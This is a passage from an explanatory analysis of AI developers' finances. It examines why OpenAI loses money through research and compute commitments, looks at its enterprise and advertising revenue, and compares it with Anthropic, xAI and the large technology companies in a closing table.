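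But free users can't explain most of the loss. The whole cost of revenue in the 2025 accounts is $7.5 billion. If OpenAI had served every customer, paying or not, at no cost, it would still have made an operating loss of $13.4 billion. (The accounts imply a gross margin of 43%, not 33%, so OpenAI may record some of the cost of free users under another heading, such as sales and marketing. Removing all of that as well would leave a loss of $7.7 billion.)

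Research is the larger cause of OpenAI's losses. The company spent $19.18 billion on it in 2025, $6 billion more than its revenue. For 2026, it planned to spend $32 billion on training models and expected $30 billion in revenue. That would be $1.07 spent on training per dollar of revenue, compared with 67 cents in Anthropic's best-case plan for the same year.

OpenAI has also ordered data centres long before it has the revenue to pay for them. By November 2025 it had committed to $1.4 trillion of computing deals over eight years, and it was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity in case future products needed it. That made it look reckless beside Anthropic at the time, but the contrast is now weaker. Anthropic has contracted to pay $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, a little over half of the $856 billion that OpenAI plans to spend over a slightly longer period. Anthropic's figure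 excludes any contracts it has yet to sign.

OpenAI's executives say they chose to run at a loss. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued in November 2025 that too little computing power was a more likely and more serious risk for the company than too much. A spokesman said demand exceeded supply and each dollar spent on infrastructure went to serving people who already relied on ChatGPT. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said margins were healthy and OpenAI could break even if it wanted to.

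Whether Friar's claim holds depends on whether it refers to operating profit or cash. In 2025 OpenAI would have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion even with no research, so it could not have made an operating profit by cutting research alone. It could have stopped burning cash, though. Its burn was about $8 billion, so cutting research by less than half would have been enough if most of that research spending was in cash. Sales would not have suffered immediately, but a lab that halved its research would soon have had worse models than its competitors.

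Altman's argument is the opposite of Dario Amodei's case for Anthropic's caution, and some evidence supports it. OpenAI underestimated demand in 2025, which reduced its margin, and Anthropic rationed its customers' usage through the spring of 2026. A lab with spare capacity can also take customers from a rival that runs short.

Altman's argument considers only whether customers will want the compute, and overlooks OpenAI's need for investors to cover its burn every year until customers pay enough. Those investors can lose patience even if OpenAI's forecast of demand is right. In December it was still trying to close a scaled-back $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The round would cover half of the burn it expects in 2027. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to go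 public below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly. Anthropic, by contrast, had more than $200 billion after its share sale and needed the money much less.

OpenAI has two growing businesses that could narrow the gap. One sells to companies, as Anthropic does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that this business had doubled in the third quarter and brought in more than half of revenue. If it brought in exactly half and had doubled since the second quarter, it produced about $2.5 billion of the quarter's $3.3 billion increase in revenue. Some of this growth came from what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts, which help sales more than profit. The business is still growing faster than OpenAI planned. Early in 2026, the company expected consumers to remain its main source of revenue until 2030.

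The other is advertising, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026. Annualized ad revenue was $1 billion in August and $2 billion before the holiday season. Friar put it at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is the better guide to an ordinary month, because Cyber Monday is a peak day for online shopping. It works out to about $2.20 a year for each of 910 million users, close to OpenAI's summer 2025 forecast of $2 per free user for 2026.

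In the same plan, OpenAI projected that revenue per free user would reach $15 in 2030, with two billion weekly users and a gross margin of 80% to 85% on this part of the business. It expected about $110 billion from free users between 2026 and 2030. If OpenAI manages that, the years of serving them at a loss will look like a sensible investment. But the amounts are still small, and a full year of advertising revenue at the Cyber Monday rate would pay for less than one month of the cash burn in 2026.

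By December OpenAI's managers seemed less willing to wait. Constantin reports that a memo from Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal before a listing planned for 2027. The phrase presumably means that a dollar of sales counts for less the later it arrives. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that managers also told staff to put short-term revenue ahead of adding users. This is a retreat from growing first and charging later, but not a plan to spend less. A company that can cut its prices can raise revenue more easily than profit.

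### xAI, smaller developers and the technology giants

Elon Musk's xAI loses less money but may be further from profit. Kwok reported that it spent $2.4 billion on research in the first quarter of 2026, which implies revenue of around $800 million and a loss of at least $1.6 billion before other costs. Relative to revenue, xAI's research spending was twice OpenAI's in 2025.

xAI has an unusual way of paying for this. SpaceX, with which it merged, collects rent from Anthropic, and the full fee of $3.75 billion a quarter is more than one and a half times what xAI spent on research in the first quarter. SpaceX has to pay for power, maintenance and chips out of that rent, so it is not all available for research. But it means that SpaceX could report better results from AI without xAI's own models selling any better.

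Google, Microsoft and Meta also build large models, but comparing them directly with the labs would be misleading. They were very profitable before generative AI, and search, software and advertising still pay for their research, so they have no break-even year to forecast. Much of their AI revenue also can't be separated from their other revenue. When Google shows an advertisement beside an AI answer to a search, for example, the sale counts as search advertising. Their data centres run older products alongside the new models, so any division of the costs would be partly arbitrary. Google and Microsoft are also suppliers to the labs. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's entire revenue, so some of the money OpenAI lost added to Microsoft's sales.

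The next table gives the latest figures for the specialist developers, but has none for Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong, or Mistral, a French one. It therefore can't show whether a smaller lab with cheaper models could become profitable sooner.

| Company | Latest revenue | Operating result | Cash flow | Expected first year of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Loss of $13.5 billion, or $10.9 billion adjusted (same quarter) | Burn of $45 billion (forecast for 2026) | 2030 |
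| Anthropic | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | GAAP loss of $0.6 billion; adjusted profit of $2.5 billion (same quarter) | $6.6 billion from operations (nine months of 2026) | 2028 in the summer 2025 guidance; 2029 in an April 2026 report |
| xAI | About $0.8 billion (first quarter of 2026) | Loss of at least $1.6 billion (same quarter, counting only research costs) | No figure | No figure |
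| Zhipu | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| MiniMax | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Mistral | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
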